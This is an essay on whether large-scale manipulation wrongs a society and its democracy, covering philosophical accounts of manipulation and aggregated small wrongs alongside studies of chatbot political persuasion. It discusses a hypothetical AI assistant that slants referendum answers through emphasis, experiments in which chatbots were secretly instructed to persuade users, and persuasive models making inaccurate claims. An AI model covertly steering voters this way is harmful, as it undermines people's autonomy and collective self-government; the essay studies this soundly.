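# How Manipulation at Scale Can Wrong a Society and Its Democracy

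## What manipulation is and what changes when it reaches a whole population

Manipulation is influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's reasoning instead of giving them reasons. Philosophers have mostly studied it between two people, such as a parent who guilt-trips an adult child. Governments, advertisers, political campaigns and technology companies can also manipulate millions of people at once, though the effect on each person may be very slight. Political philosophers disagree about whether such influence wrongs the public as a whole, only its individual members, or nobody to any serious degree.

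### Manipulation and its neighbours

Suppose Anna wants her flatmate Ben to clean the kitchen. She could use rational persuasion, pointing out that the sink smells and that they have guests on Saturday, which are reasons Ben can check, weigh and reject. She could coerce him by threatening to throw his things into the street, which would leave giving in as his only sensible option. She could deceive him by falsely saying that his mother is on her way. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) uses much the same lie as its example of deception, in which the target reasons well from a false belief. Or she could manipulate him by sighing and mentioning how tired she is. She may say nothing false, and Ben can still refuse, but if this works, it is because he feels far guiltier than a few dirty pans deserve.

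Philosophers disagree about what makes a case like this one manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), most accounts treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and each handles some cases well and others badly. Trickery fits Iago, who feeds Othello false suspicions, but not a teenager nagging for a phone. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation has to be hidden, because people can take an influence into account once they notice it. Critics reply that guilt trips often work on people who can see what is going on. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, discuss a harder example, a politician who wins votes with sound arguments for protecting the environment but does not care about it. She does not bypass anyone's reason, yet some philosophers would say that she manipulates her voters. A few writers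 have given up on a strict definition and use the word for a family of loosely similar cases.

Here manipulation means influence that works by exploiting or bypassing weaknesses in someone's reasoning, rather than by giving them reasons they can assess. *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (Benn and Lazar, 2021) uses a similar condition. It counts influence as manipulative if it undermines a person's power to decide in order to change what they do, for example by preying on emotions, passing whims or mental shortcuts. Neither account requires secrecy. Under the definition used here, the environmental politician does not count as manipulating anyone. The definition also excludes gerrymandering, the redrawing of electoral districts to favour one party. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) classes gerrymandering as "situational" manipulation because it changes the effect of people's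 votes without changing anyone's mind. The definition leaves open whether a manipulator must intend to manipulate, which is disputed and matters a good deal for software.

Influences that contain only true information are harder to classify. There is some evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when the surgeon says that 90% of patients survive it than when she says that 10% die. Both statements give the same fact, so the wording affects the choice without adding a reason. Choosing which facts to present can have a similar effect. An accurate nutrition label, for example, may lead shoppers to think more about health and less about taste. Not everyone would call the surgeon or the label manipulative, but the working definition applies to the extent that the decision depended on how the information was presented.

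### Harms, wrongs and numbers

A harm sets back someone's interests, while a wrong breaches a duty owed to them. A baker who opens a better shop harms the baker next door without wronging him. An act can also wrong someone while leaving them better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into staying away, and she is better off as a result. Still, it would have been better if the friend had found an honest way to help, which suggests he did her some wrong. Philosophers call such an act *pro tanto* wrong, meaning there is a real moral reason against it, though other considerations may outweigh that reason.

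Benn and Lazar find two things wrong with manipulation. It undermines the target's autonomy, and it treats the manipulator as the target's superior, entitled to bend the target's will. Neither wrong requires the target to end up worse off. If a public can be wronged at all, it might also be wronged without being harmed, for example when manipulation tips a vote towards a policy that happens to be better.

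Manipulation is harder to judge when it reaches many people at once. In 2012 Facebook's data scientists altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week, showing some of them fewer posts with positive words and others fewer with negative ones, to find out whether moods would spread. The legal scholar Sunstein opens the chapter of *Manipulation* that defines the term with this experiment. For any single user, the change meant little more than a somewhat gloomier or sunnier week online, but Facebook was testing whether it could shift the mood of a crowd. Benn and Lazar use the term "stochastic manipulation" for influence that is unlikely to change any one person's behaviour but has a real effect on a group. "Emergent manipulation" is a more ambitious idea. It refers to manipulation of a group that does not reduce to the manipulation of particular members.

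### When the crowd is an electorate

Unlike Facebook's users, voters have to reach a decision together, and the result binds the losing side, people who stayed at home and children who could not vote. A political decision or authority is legitimate if citizens have reason to accept it as binding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes this normative sense from the sociologist Max Weber's descriptive one, in which a regime is legitimate if the people under it believe in it. The descriptive sense is no use for judging manipulation, because a government that manipulated its citizens into trusting it would become more legitimate the better it succeeded.

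Legitimacy also differs from justice. John Rawls thought that unjust institutions could be legitimate, but that just institutions were always legitimate. Philip Pettit holds that a state may impose a just social order and still lack legitimacy because it imposed that order in the wrong way. This disagreement matters for manipulated votes that turn out well, since on a view like Pettit's, a good result does not settle whether citizens had reason to accept it.

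The *demos*, from the Greek for "people", is the people of a political community considered as a self-governing body. Collective self-government means that the demos makes its own political decisions, through processes its members can regard as theirs. Manipulation obviously threatens this, at least in bad cases. Democratic governments are supposed to answer to public opinion, and as Noggle points out, a governing elite that manipulates the public may be moulding the opinion it claims to answer to. It is much less obvious that a slight but widespread influence also threatens self-government.

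### Interactional and structural critiques

Benn and Lazar distinguish two ways of criticising a social practice. An *interactional* critique looks at what one party does to another and rests on self-authenticating claims. A claim, in their sense, is a fact about a person that can give other people duties, and a self-authenticating claim is enough to do so on its own. If Anna reads Ben's diary, Ben has a complaint whether or not anyone else agrees. Benn and Lazar's own example is slavery. Abolitionists needed supporters to win, but enslaved people's claims to freedom did not depend on anyone's support.

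A *structural* critique concerns the social arrangements that many interactions build up, including who ends up with power, knowledge and resources, and cumulative effects that are small for each person but large in total. Sometimes the critique can be traced back to individuals, because the arrangement eventually damages something that each of them can claim, but often it cannot. Benn and Lazar argue that no individual has a self-authenticating claim to a particular distribution of power, or to one cumulative outcome over another. Ben can insist that Anna leave his diary alone, but he cannot insist, just as an individual, that his country have five search engines instead of two. People have to settle such things together, so the support of others is part of what makes the cause a good one, as in a campaign for national self-determination.

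This point has limits. Most supporters of democracy think that each citizen can demand an equal vote, and that is surely a claim about power. But it concerns the citizen's own standing and leaves most of the wider distribution of power open, including whether a country has three newspaper owners or thirty.

Even in its modest form, the point is a problem for the view that mass manipulation wrongs people. A wrong requires a victim with a claim. If the damage lies in a cumulative outcome, and no individual has a claim to a particular cumulative outcome, it is unclear who can complain. People who worry about AI and elections give at least three answers, often together.

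### One referendum and three claims

Suppose a country is about to vote on joining a customs union with its neighbours, and a quarter of the voters ask the same privately owned AI assistant about it. Everything it tells them is true, but it presents the case for joining first, with vivid examples, and the objections later, in drier prose. Part of the answers' effect comes from this order and style rather than from the arguments, so the answers are slightly manipulative by the working definition. One in every hundred people who ask votes differently as a result. For now, it does not matter whether anyone at the company intended the answers to favour joining.

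The example is invented, but its elements are plausible. About half of US adults now use chatbots and roughly a quarter do so daily, according to a Pew survey cited in *AI and Elections* by States United, a US democracy organisation. A smaller share, 13%, get news from chatbots, according to a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults by Pew Research Center (2026). Estimates of how many have used AI for election information run from 8% to 40%, depending on how the pollster asks, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a post by Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project. For the same post, 160 ChatGPT users in five states asked the same questions in their own accounts in the last days before the 2026 midterms, with the assistant's memory of earlier conversations switched on and then off. Two AI judges rated the answers for partisan slant without knowing whether memory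 had been on. In these preliminary results, memory moved answers towards the user's own party by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The judges found an outright voting recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the slant seemed to come from emphasis.

The imagined assistant also works through emphasis, but it tilts everyone's answers the same way, whereas ChatGPT's memory tilted Democrats' answers one way and Republicans' the other. The Princeton group also did not measure whether anybody voted differently. An assistant's general politics may be a poor guide to its lean on a referendum. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) compares language models' answers to abstract political questionnaires, which tend to be left of centre, with their positions on 48 Swiss federal referenda, which clustered nearer the centre. A model's place on a Swiss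 voting-advice questionnaire did not predict its positions on the referenda. The paper nonetheless calls a model that people consult on such questions an "unelected participant" in politics.

One objection to the assistant that favours the customs union is the **adding-up claim**, which holds that many small wrongs to individuals make a large one. On this view, each voter whose reasoning the assistant exploited has a very small complaint against the company, and the wrong to the public is the total of these complaints. This is still an interactional critique, applied to many people, so those who never used the assistant have no complaint, even if they lost the referendum because of it. Defenders of the claim have to show that the individual wrongs are real and that trivial wrongs to different people can be added together.

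According to the **collective-victim claim**, the company has wronged the demos itself. The complaint belongs to the people as a body, so citizens who have never used the assistant share it equally with those who have. Someone could accept this claim and still think that no individual voter has a serious complaint. The wrong is still interactional, since one party does something to another, but the wronged party is a public. Defenders of the claim therefore need to explain how anyone can have duties to a body that has no single mind, and what exactly the company interfered with.

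According to the **unjust-arrangement claim**, it is unjust that a quarter of the electorate gets its account of the arguments from one company, which the voters did not choose and cannot inspect or dismiss. On this view, the arrangement would be unjust even if the assistant manipulated no one, and the assistant's lean only makes the injustice easier to see. Benn and Lazar's concern is mostly of this kind. Stochastic manipulation troubles them less because of its effect on the people it sways than because of the power it gives a few over whole populations. Defenders of this claim have to explain why such power is unjust when its holder uses it well, and who gets to decide on a better arrangement.

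Not all of the claims depend on someone having been manipulated. If the company notices the lean and removes it before anyone has asked a question, nobody has suffered even a small manipulation, so the adding-up claim and the collective-victim claim no longer apply. The unjust-arrangement claim is as strong as before, because the company can still put the lean back.

Or suppose there are two assistants with equal numbers of users, leaning equally hard in opposite directions. For someone who adds up individual wrongs, this is about twice as bad as one assistant. For someone worried about concentrated power, it is probably better, since two companies now share the influence that one held. On the collective-victim claim, the answer depends on what each company owes the demos. If its duty is not to distort the result, the two leans cancel out and little wrong has been done. If its duty is not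 to interfere with how members of the demos form their views, the second assistant has made things worse. The same question arises in a landslide. If the customs union wins by thirty points, a lean of this size did not decide the vote, but the assistant influenced its users just as it would have in a close race.

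## How small shifts in opinion change collective outcomes

A slight influence on many people can change who wins a vote, whether or not it wrongs anyone. The size of the change depends on three numbers:

*net shift = number of voters × share exposed × net effect per exposed person*

The effect has to be net because influence can backfire. If a message moves 3% of the people who see it from candidate B to candidate A, and 2% from A to B, its net effect is a 1% shift toward A.

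Suppose 10 million people vote. An AI assistant reaches 40% of them, or 4 million people, and a net 1% of those, or 40,000, switch from B to A. Each switch takes a vote from B and gives it to A, so the gap between the candidates changes by 80,000 votes, or 0.8 percentage points. That is enough for A to win if B would otherwise have won by 50.3% to 49.7%, but not if B would have won by 51% to 49%. In the customs-union referendum, where a quarter of the voters asked the assistant and one in a hundred of them voted differently as a result, the gap changes by half a percentage point if they all switched the same way. Bringing a new voter to the polls changes the gap by only one vote, half as much as converting an existing voter.

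Suppose the same 40,000 people switch, but each chooses a direction by coin toss. The expected net shift is zero. Chance will usually leave a small surplus on one side, typically about 200 voters (the standard deviation, which is the square root of 40,000). The gap between the candidates then moves by about 400 votes instead of 80,000.

Even a much stronger influence would move the gap less if it pushed people in no particular direction. If an influence so confused 4 million evenly split voters that they all voted by coin toss, the gap would typically move by about 2,000 votes, a fortieth of what the weak but one-sided influence achieved. This assumes that people vote independently. Friends and neighbours copy each other, so real swings would be larger, but still smaller than the swing from the one-sided influence.

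Whether influences push people in the same direction matters more than how strongly they push. Most of the things that sway voters, such as a rude canvasser or a cousin's opinion, push different people different ways and largely cancel out. A lean in a popular AI assistant would not cancel out, because it would push many people the same way. For this reason, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues warned in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024) that even weak biases in widely used models could significantly affect a population's political beliefs. At the time, there was little evidence about how much a chatbot changes anyone's mind.

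### A reminder on Facebook

The best-known measurement of a tiny effect on a huge population comes from the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, when Robert Bond and colleagues randomly varied what 61 million Facebook users saw about voting. Most got a reminder with pictures of friends who had already voted, some got a plain reminder, and some got nothing. The researchers matched about 6 million users to public voting records. The pictures raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points compared with the plain reminder, according to a later paper, *Social networks and voter turnout*. The plain reminder had no effect, according to UC San Diego, where one of the researchers worked. The team estimated that the message brought out 60,000 extra voters directly and another 280,000 through their friends.

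*Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) reports that the team repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election, this time matching 15 million users to records from 13 states. Turnout was 74.08% among people assigned to get the full set of messages and 73.91% among those assigned none. After adjusting for who had voted in 2010, the researchers estimated the effect at 0.24 percentage points, which they scaled up to about 90,000 extra voters, plus 180,000 of their close friends.

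These totals are uncertain. The confidence interval for the direct effect runs from 0.03 to 0.44 percentage points, so by the same method the messages might have directly brought out between 11,000 and 160,000 voters. The interval is wide partly because only about 150,000 of the matched users got no message, as Facebook wanted most people to have the same experience on election day.

Facebook's message did not favour a party and went to nearly everyone, so the extra votes presumably split between the parties in about the same proportions as its users. If the company had shown the message only to one party's supporters, nearly all of the extra votes would have gone to that party.

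### Chatbots that argue

The evidence on changing minds is newer. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports an experiment in which nearly 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues, with each model told which position to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. In the average set-up, they moved 9.4 points further towards the model's position than people who had no such conversation.

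The models persuaded people mainly with facts, or with claims that looked like facts. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than a point. However, the more claims a model made, the less accurate they tended to be. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use information, and 78% of the time otherwise. In the most persuasive set-ups, nearly 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. Perhaps accuracy fell because a model pushed to produce more evidence runs out of good evidence. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, since a model told to make up facts was no more persuasive than one that was not.

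By this report's definitions, much of the opinion change in the experiments is rational persuasion, and some is deception. The experiments were not designed to separate either from manipulation. A shift of a given size has the same effect on a collective outcome whichever of the three caused it, but it would be a mistake to count all of the measured change as manipulation.

Policy opinions are also easier to move than votes for a well-known politician. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for real candidates. In the American experiment, more than 2,000 people talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. These are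 points on a rating scale, and most people who warm to Harris by four points still vote for Trump. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that short chats also moved people towards the candidate they liked less in similar experiments in Canada and Poland. The chatbots got more facts wrong when they argued for right-wing positions, according to Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

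Newer models are more persuasive. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found chatbots and campaign adverts about equally persuasive. Less than a year later, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven more recent models on about 19,000 people. A conversation with a chatbot raised support by 20 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. A campaign video raised it by 13.5 points.

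*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by about 13. The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers limited it to short messages at human speed, which cut the number of checkable claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Participants were bad at noticing false claims, and these were associated with persuasion about as strongly as true claims were.

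All of these models had instructions to persuade. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) found that models without such instructions also shift people's views, though by less.

### From the survey to the ballot box

Sceptics have several good reasons to expect far fewer than one in five people to change sides after talking to a chatbot. If that many did, elections would already look very different.

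The people in these experiments had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot for pay. Outside such studies, most people ask chatbots about other things, such as recipes or spreadsheets. Participants in Lin's study also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects may not carry over to real campaigns, as Nature Asia (2025) cautions.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota use it for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Others kept the normal chatbot for the next eight weeks and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation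 about basic income.

One open conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, while eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved it by 0.034, about a tenth as much. When the researchers treated support for a monthly payment of $1,500 as a vote in a referendum, the open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion shifted it by one.

The hidden instruction mostly failed because the chatbot had few openings to bring up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered the topic, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the app partway through. The chatbot was also brief, with a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose habits gave it more openings had more than twice as many conversations about basic income but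 were no more persuaded. Participants rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the normal one and were a little less keen to keep using it.

One percentage point is also the shift that moved 40,000 votes in the worked example. Velez and colleagues accept that an effect this small could matter in a close election, but their confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. Among 4 million users, that ranges from 64,000 people switching against the chatbot's argument to 148,000 switching in its favour. Unlike a real campaign, the experiment had its chatbot argue against whatever each person already believed, so it pushed supporters one way and opponents the other. A company that wanted basic income would push everyone towards it, and could gain votes only from people who did not already support it.

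Persuasion was probably easier because few Americans have firm views on basic income. Elections come up less often than the economy. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% included a request for a voting recommendation, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. The share of users who ask about an election at some point must be higher, because each user has many conversations. But people who bring up politics tend to be the most engaged, and usually the hardest to persuade.

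Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with some of their 2025 participants after a month, roughly 40% of the effect remained. In their later study, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A persuader can avoid this by waiting until just before the vote. An assistant that people use every day could in principle also repeat its message, although the stealth experiment found no clear sign that the effect grew from week to week.

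If opposing campaigns use equally persuasive chatbots on the same voters, the net effect is about zero. This is more reassuring about campaign chatbots than about an assistant that supporters of both sides use, because no rival automatically offsets the assistant's lean. Rival campaigns may also depend on the same few AI companies, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these companies could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models can be used to argue for.

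Studies of real campaigns support the sceptics. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact, such as canvassing and mail, in American general elections. Their best estimate of its average effect on people's choice of candidate was zero. Alexander Coppock and colleagues ran 59 experiments on political adverts and found small effects whatever the message, the sender or the audience. Before the 2020 presidential election, researchers working with Meta hid political adverts from tens of thousands of Facebook and Instagram users for six weeks, and found no detectable effect on turnout or on how people rated the candidates. Felix Simon and Sacha Altay use such evidence to argue that alarm about generative AI in elections is premature, since mass persuasion was always difficult and making content cheaper to produce does not draw people's attention to it.

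The Meta study hid all political adverts, so it removed both sides' adverts at once. It found that the adverts together changed little, which is what one would expect if the two sides were cancelling each other out. One side's adverts might still have had an effect if the other side had stayed silent. The sceptical evidence is strongest for famous candidates in heavily fought elections. It is weaker for cases like the customs-union vote, where many people have no settled view and a large share of them get the arguments from the same source.

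### What a persuaded voter costs

Campaigns have to pay for attention, so in 2025 Chen and colleagues compared chatbots with adverts by their cost per persuaded voter, which is the cost of reaching one person divided by the chance of persuading them. They assumed that a YouTube advert costs five cents per viewer and persuades one viewer in 2,000, or $100 per persuaded voter. Getting someone to talk to a chatbot cost between $2.39 and $3.68, depending on how the researchers recruited people. If one conversation in 20 changes a vote, as they assumed, a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter.

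The comparison is less certain than it looks, because which method is cheaper depends on guesses, as Chen and colleagues more or less acknowledge. In their surveys, adverts and chatbots both had an effect of about five points a month later. The researchers cut the adverts' effect to a hundredth, to allow for people paying less attention in real life. That was the most pessimistic guess among the 12 experts they had asked. The median guess was that adverts keep 14% of their effect, which would lower the cost to about $7 per persuaded voter. The researchers did not discount the chatbots' effect at all. If it also kept only 14%, persuading a voter by chatbot would cost roughly $340 to $530.

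Chatbots were also hard to scale up. When the team advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered people a dollar to talk to it, 8,253 people saw the advert and 73 wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advert to 130 million Americans would yield about 57,000 votes. The company behind a popular assistant already has users, but they have no particular reason to bring up politics.

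In the 2026 US midterms, some campaigns used AI chatbots to converse with voters by text message. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that campaigns load the chatbots with approved material, and that they can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in heavily Republican West Virginia, used them in his campaign, though he called himself "personally pretty against AI". In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026), some people in the political texting business said that political texts are limited and annoying, and that AI will not improve them.

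One vendor, Vector Political, told OPB that by July it had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations (*Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*, 2026). It said about 5–10% of people replied, and 10–20% of those continued for ten texts or more. At those rates, a campaign that texted a million voters might get 5,000 to 20,000 long conversations. If one in 20 of these changed a vote, as in the cost estimates, the campaign would gain 250 to 1,000 votes. That could decide a tight local race but little else, and the estimate is probably too high, because people who text back at length may have already made up their minds. The vendor's figures don't measure any effect on votes. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* reports that political texts of any kind have only a slight effect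 even on turnout, which is easier to change.

### The least certain number

Of the three numbers in the formula, the size of the electorate is public, but the share exposed is much less certain. Polls disagree widely about how many Americans have used AI for election information, and many of those people will never have seen a slanted answer. But AI companies have records of what their assistants told people, so they could count exposure fairly well.

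The net effect per exposed person is the least certain figure. In the stealth experiment alone, the estimates were one percentage point for hidden persuasion and 21 for an open conversation. Among 4 million people, one point would be 40,000 votes and 21 points would be 840,000. The hidden case is closer to what people fear from an assistant, and its effect on votes may not have been above zero.

No company can calculate this number from its records, because it depends on how the same people would have voted without the influence. Measuring it requires a comparison group that uses a neutral version of the same assistant, which assumes that people can agree on what neutral means. It also requires a great many participants. Velez and colleagues based their one-point estimate on 2,566 people, but they would have needed about 76,000 to make it accurate to within half a point either way.

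## Whether many trivial influences add up to a serious wrong

If 10 million people vote on the customs union and a quarter of them ask the assistant, its slanted answers change the votes of 25,000 people, or 1% of its users. The rest vote as they would have anyway. Even those who switch each lose very little, since one vote almost never decides a referendum. According to the adding-up claim, the company has still done something serious, because it has committed millions of slight wrongs at once. Philosophers have argued for half a century about whether slight wrongs add up, mostly using invented stories about beans, water and torture.

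### Beans and torturers

Jonathan Glover published one of the first of these stories in 1975. A hundred hungry bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch. A week later they are hungry again but now feel guilty. They notice that each lunch consists of 100 beans and that nobody can tell the difference a single bean makes, so this time each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers are just as hungry as they were after the first raid, but in Glover's ending, quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013), the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm".

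Glover thought each bandit was responsible for a fraction of the harm. Under his Principle of Divisibility, if it takes a hundred acts to cause a detectable harm, each act causes a hundredth of it. That seems right about the beans, but Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, objects that Glover hardly argues for the principle and mostly points out how unpleasant it would be to reject it.

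Derek Parfit gives the most famous version. In the "Bad Old Days" of *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984), each of a thousand torturers turns the switch on one victim's machine a thousand times. The victim cannot feel the difference that any one turn makes, but ends the day in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, yet no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers, and thinks they act just as wrongly as they did in the Bad Old Days.

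One explanation Parfit considers is that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. Each torturer would then add a little to the pain of a thousand people, which comes to as much suffering as the torturer used to inflict on one. Parfit believes this, but he prefers not to rely on it because many people deny that a pain can get worse without anyone feeling it. His other explanation is that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. He needs this principle anyway for a simpler case, in which two gunmen shoot the same man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. Both gunmen plainly did wrong, even though neither made a difference to whether the man died.

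Parfit restricts the principle so that it does not make everybody a wrongdoer. He defines the people who together cause a harm as the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently. This leaves out bystanders, such as Fred Astaire in his example. The torturers must also know what they are doing and believe that enough others will join in for the victims to suffer.

### Does one more act matter?

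The philosopher Shelly Kagan thinks that we can usually explain why an individual act is wrong without appealing to what the group does together. In *Do I Make a Difference?* (Kagan, 2011), he points out that many small acts have a small chance of triggering something large. If a shop reorders chickens in crates of 25, most purchases change nothing, but about one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more birds. A shopper who does not know whether hers will trigger an order should count it as adding one chicken to the shop's orders on average. More generally, if *n* people act and one of the acts triggers a total harm of *B*, each act has an expected harm of *B/n*. An act is wrong if its expected harm is greater than the good it does.

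*B/n* is also the share Glover would assign to each person, but Kagan rejects shares. If five people save 25 lives when four of them would have been enough, shares would credit each of them with five lives. The fifth rescuer could then justify staying, though his help made no difference, even if he could have saved someone else who died.

Voting suits Kagan's approach well, because an election has a sharp threshold. Parfit makes a similar calculation about American presidential elections. On one estimate, a vote in a large marginal state has a one in a hundred million chance of deciding who wins. But the result affects 200 million Americans (in 1984), so voting for the better candidate is worthwhile if her winning would benefit them, on average, by more than half the burden of voting.

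An act's average effect can mislead someone who knows more about the particular case. Mark Budolfson, in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018), argues against relying on expected consequences. As *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) notes, one of his points is that a supply chain may contain buffers, so a shopper can be fairly sure that her purchase is nowhere near a threshold. Similarly, a voter who sees a big lead in the polls can be fairly sure that her vote won't decide the election.

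The case of the torturers is harder for Kagan because no switch seems to trigger anything, but he argues that one of them must. The victim says he is not in pain when all the switches are off and says he is when all thousand are on, so his answer has to change at some switch, and that switch made a difference to how he felt. Spiekermann replies that the victim may find each step exactly like the last when he compares the two, and still realise at some point that it has started to hurt. People can have the same experience with water that warms very slowly.

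Spiekermann's own solution is to treat the other torturers' choices as still open. Suppose the victim can feel the difference when two more buttons are pressed, but not when only one is. Each torturer then belongs to many pairs that could together cause pain the victim notices, so each adds to the expected harm as long as the others might or might not press theirs. If 999 torturers have already pressed their buttons and cannot undo it, Spiekermann thinks the last one does nothing wrong by pressing too.

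Julia Nefsky thinks that an act can help bring something about without making a difference to it. Her main example is a case of Parfit's in which thousands of people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for thousands of thirsty men in the desert. Each pint gives each man one extra, unnoticeable drop. A pint can help as long as it is uncertain whether the men will get enough water and pints like it may determine whether they do. A pint cannot help if a machine is going to fill the cart anyway. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky, 2023), she argues that any good solution has to treat these two situations differently.

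Nefsky criticizes the idea that taking part is enough. Christopher Kutz developed a well-known version of it using the bombing of Dresden, in which so many airmen took part that none made much difference to the firestorm. On his "complicity principle", people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally participate, whatever difference they make. Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, adds that there would be something morally wrong with an airman who did not care what happened because he had not affected the number of deaths. Nefsky objects that if a pint of water is useless, it is hard to see why pouring it in counts as doing one's part. If it counts because it expresses solidarity, one could express solidarity by holding up a banner instead.

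### One company and 2.5 million users

The customs-union company cannot argue that its own contribution made no difference, because it sets the assistant's behaviour once for everybody and can work out the total effect in advance. Spiekermann makes a similar point about carbon emissions. A short Sunday drive may do no detectable harm, but the driver's emissions over a whole year may, and we can judge those instead.

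The lean also has a real chance of deciding the referendum. Suppose the polls suggest that the gap will be between 5 points in favour of joining and 5 points against, with every result in that range equally likely. The range covers a million votes and the lean moves the gap by 50,000, so it has a one in 20 chance of deciding the result. A single person who switches sides has a chance of about one in 500,000.

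Now suppose joining would be a mistake that cost the 10 million voters an average of $100 each, or $1 billion in total. The company's lean then has an expected cost of $50 million, or $20 per user of the assistant. But a user who switches sides costs *herself* only 0.02 cents in expectation.

The puzzle about separate agents arises again if 100 small companies have 25,000 users each and all their assistants happen to lean the same way. Each company then has only a one in 2,000 chance of deciding the vote. For Kagan, each does a hundredth of the expected harm that the big company did. For Parfit, each acts wrongly if it knows about the others. Nefsky could say that each helps to bring about the result while it is still open. Kutz's principle would not cover these companies, because it applies only to companies that mean to act together.

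Even a single company, though, differs from the wrongdoers in the older stories because it spreads its influence thinly over many people. In the Bad Old Days, a thousand small acts fall on the same victim and add up to severe pain. In both of the bandits' raids, every villager loses his whole lunch. The company is more like a lone bandit who takes one bean from each of 2.5 million plates across a city, which gives him 2.5 million beans but leaves nobody hungry.

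Parfit describes a similar case. One morning only one torturer turns up for work, and he finds that the victims are already in fairly severe pain from natural causes. He presses his button, which makes no noticeable difference to any of them. Parfit was inclined to think this man acts wrongly, but he knew many people who disagreed, and he did not think their view implausible.

Regular users may be in a worse position than people who lose one bean. Someone who asks the assistant about politics every week for years is closer to the victims of the Bad Old Days, because the small acts all affect the same person. But as Benn and Lazar point out about repeated adverts, the exposures are not independent chances to influence someone, one of which is bound to succeed eventually. A person who has ignored an advert nine times will probably ignore it again.

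### The argument from failed attempts

The assistant's influence could be slight in two ways. It might shift everyone's opinion a little, as the lone bandit takes a bean from every plate, or it might have no effect on 99 people and change the hundredth person's vote. Stochastic manipulation is the second kind, and Benn and Lazar do not think it gravely wrongs the people it targets.

Part of their reason is that little is at stake for each person. They think manipulation is more serious the more it succeeds and the worse the resulting choice is for the person who makes it. A voter who changes sides will almost certainly not change how she is governed. They make an exception for people whose whole view of the world has changed because of what platforms showed them, and those people may not show up in an average.

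They also make a more surprising claim, which is that a low chance of success makes manipulation less wrong even when it succeeds. They support this with a *reductio*, which assumes the opposite and derives something absurd. Suppose Anna manipulates Ben by a method that is almost certain to work, and it does. She then tries a long shot on 25 other people. It works on Carla and fails on the other 24. In these terms, the argument runs as follows:

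1. Assume that Anna wrongs Carla as seriously as she wrongs Ben.
2. Attempting a wrong is usually wrong as well. Carla has more to complain about than the people on whom the same long shot failed, but not very much more. So Anna wrongs each of the 24 almost as seriously as she wrongs Carla.
3. It follows that she wrongs each of the 24 almost as seriously as she wrongs Ben.
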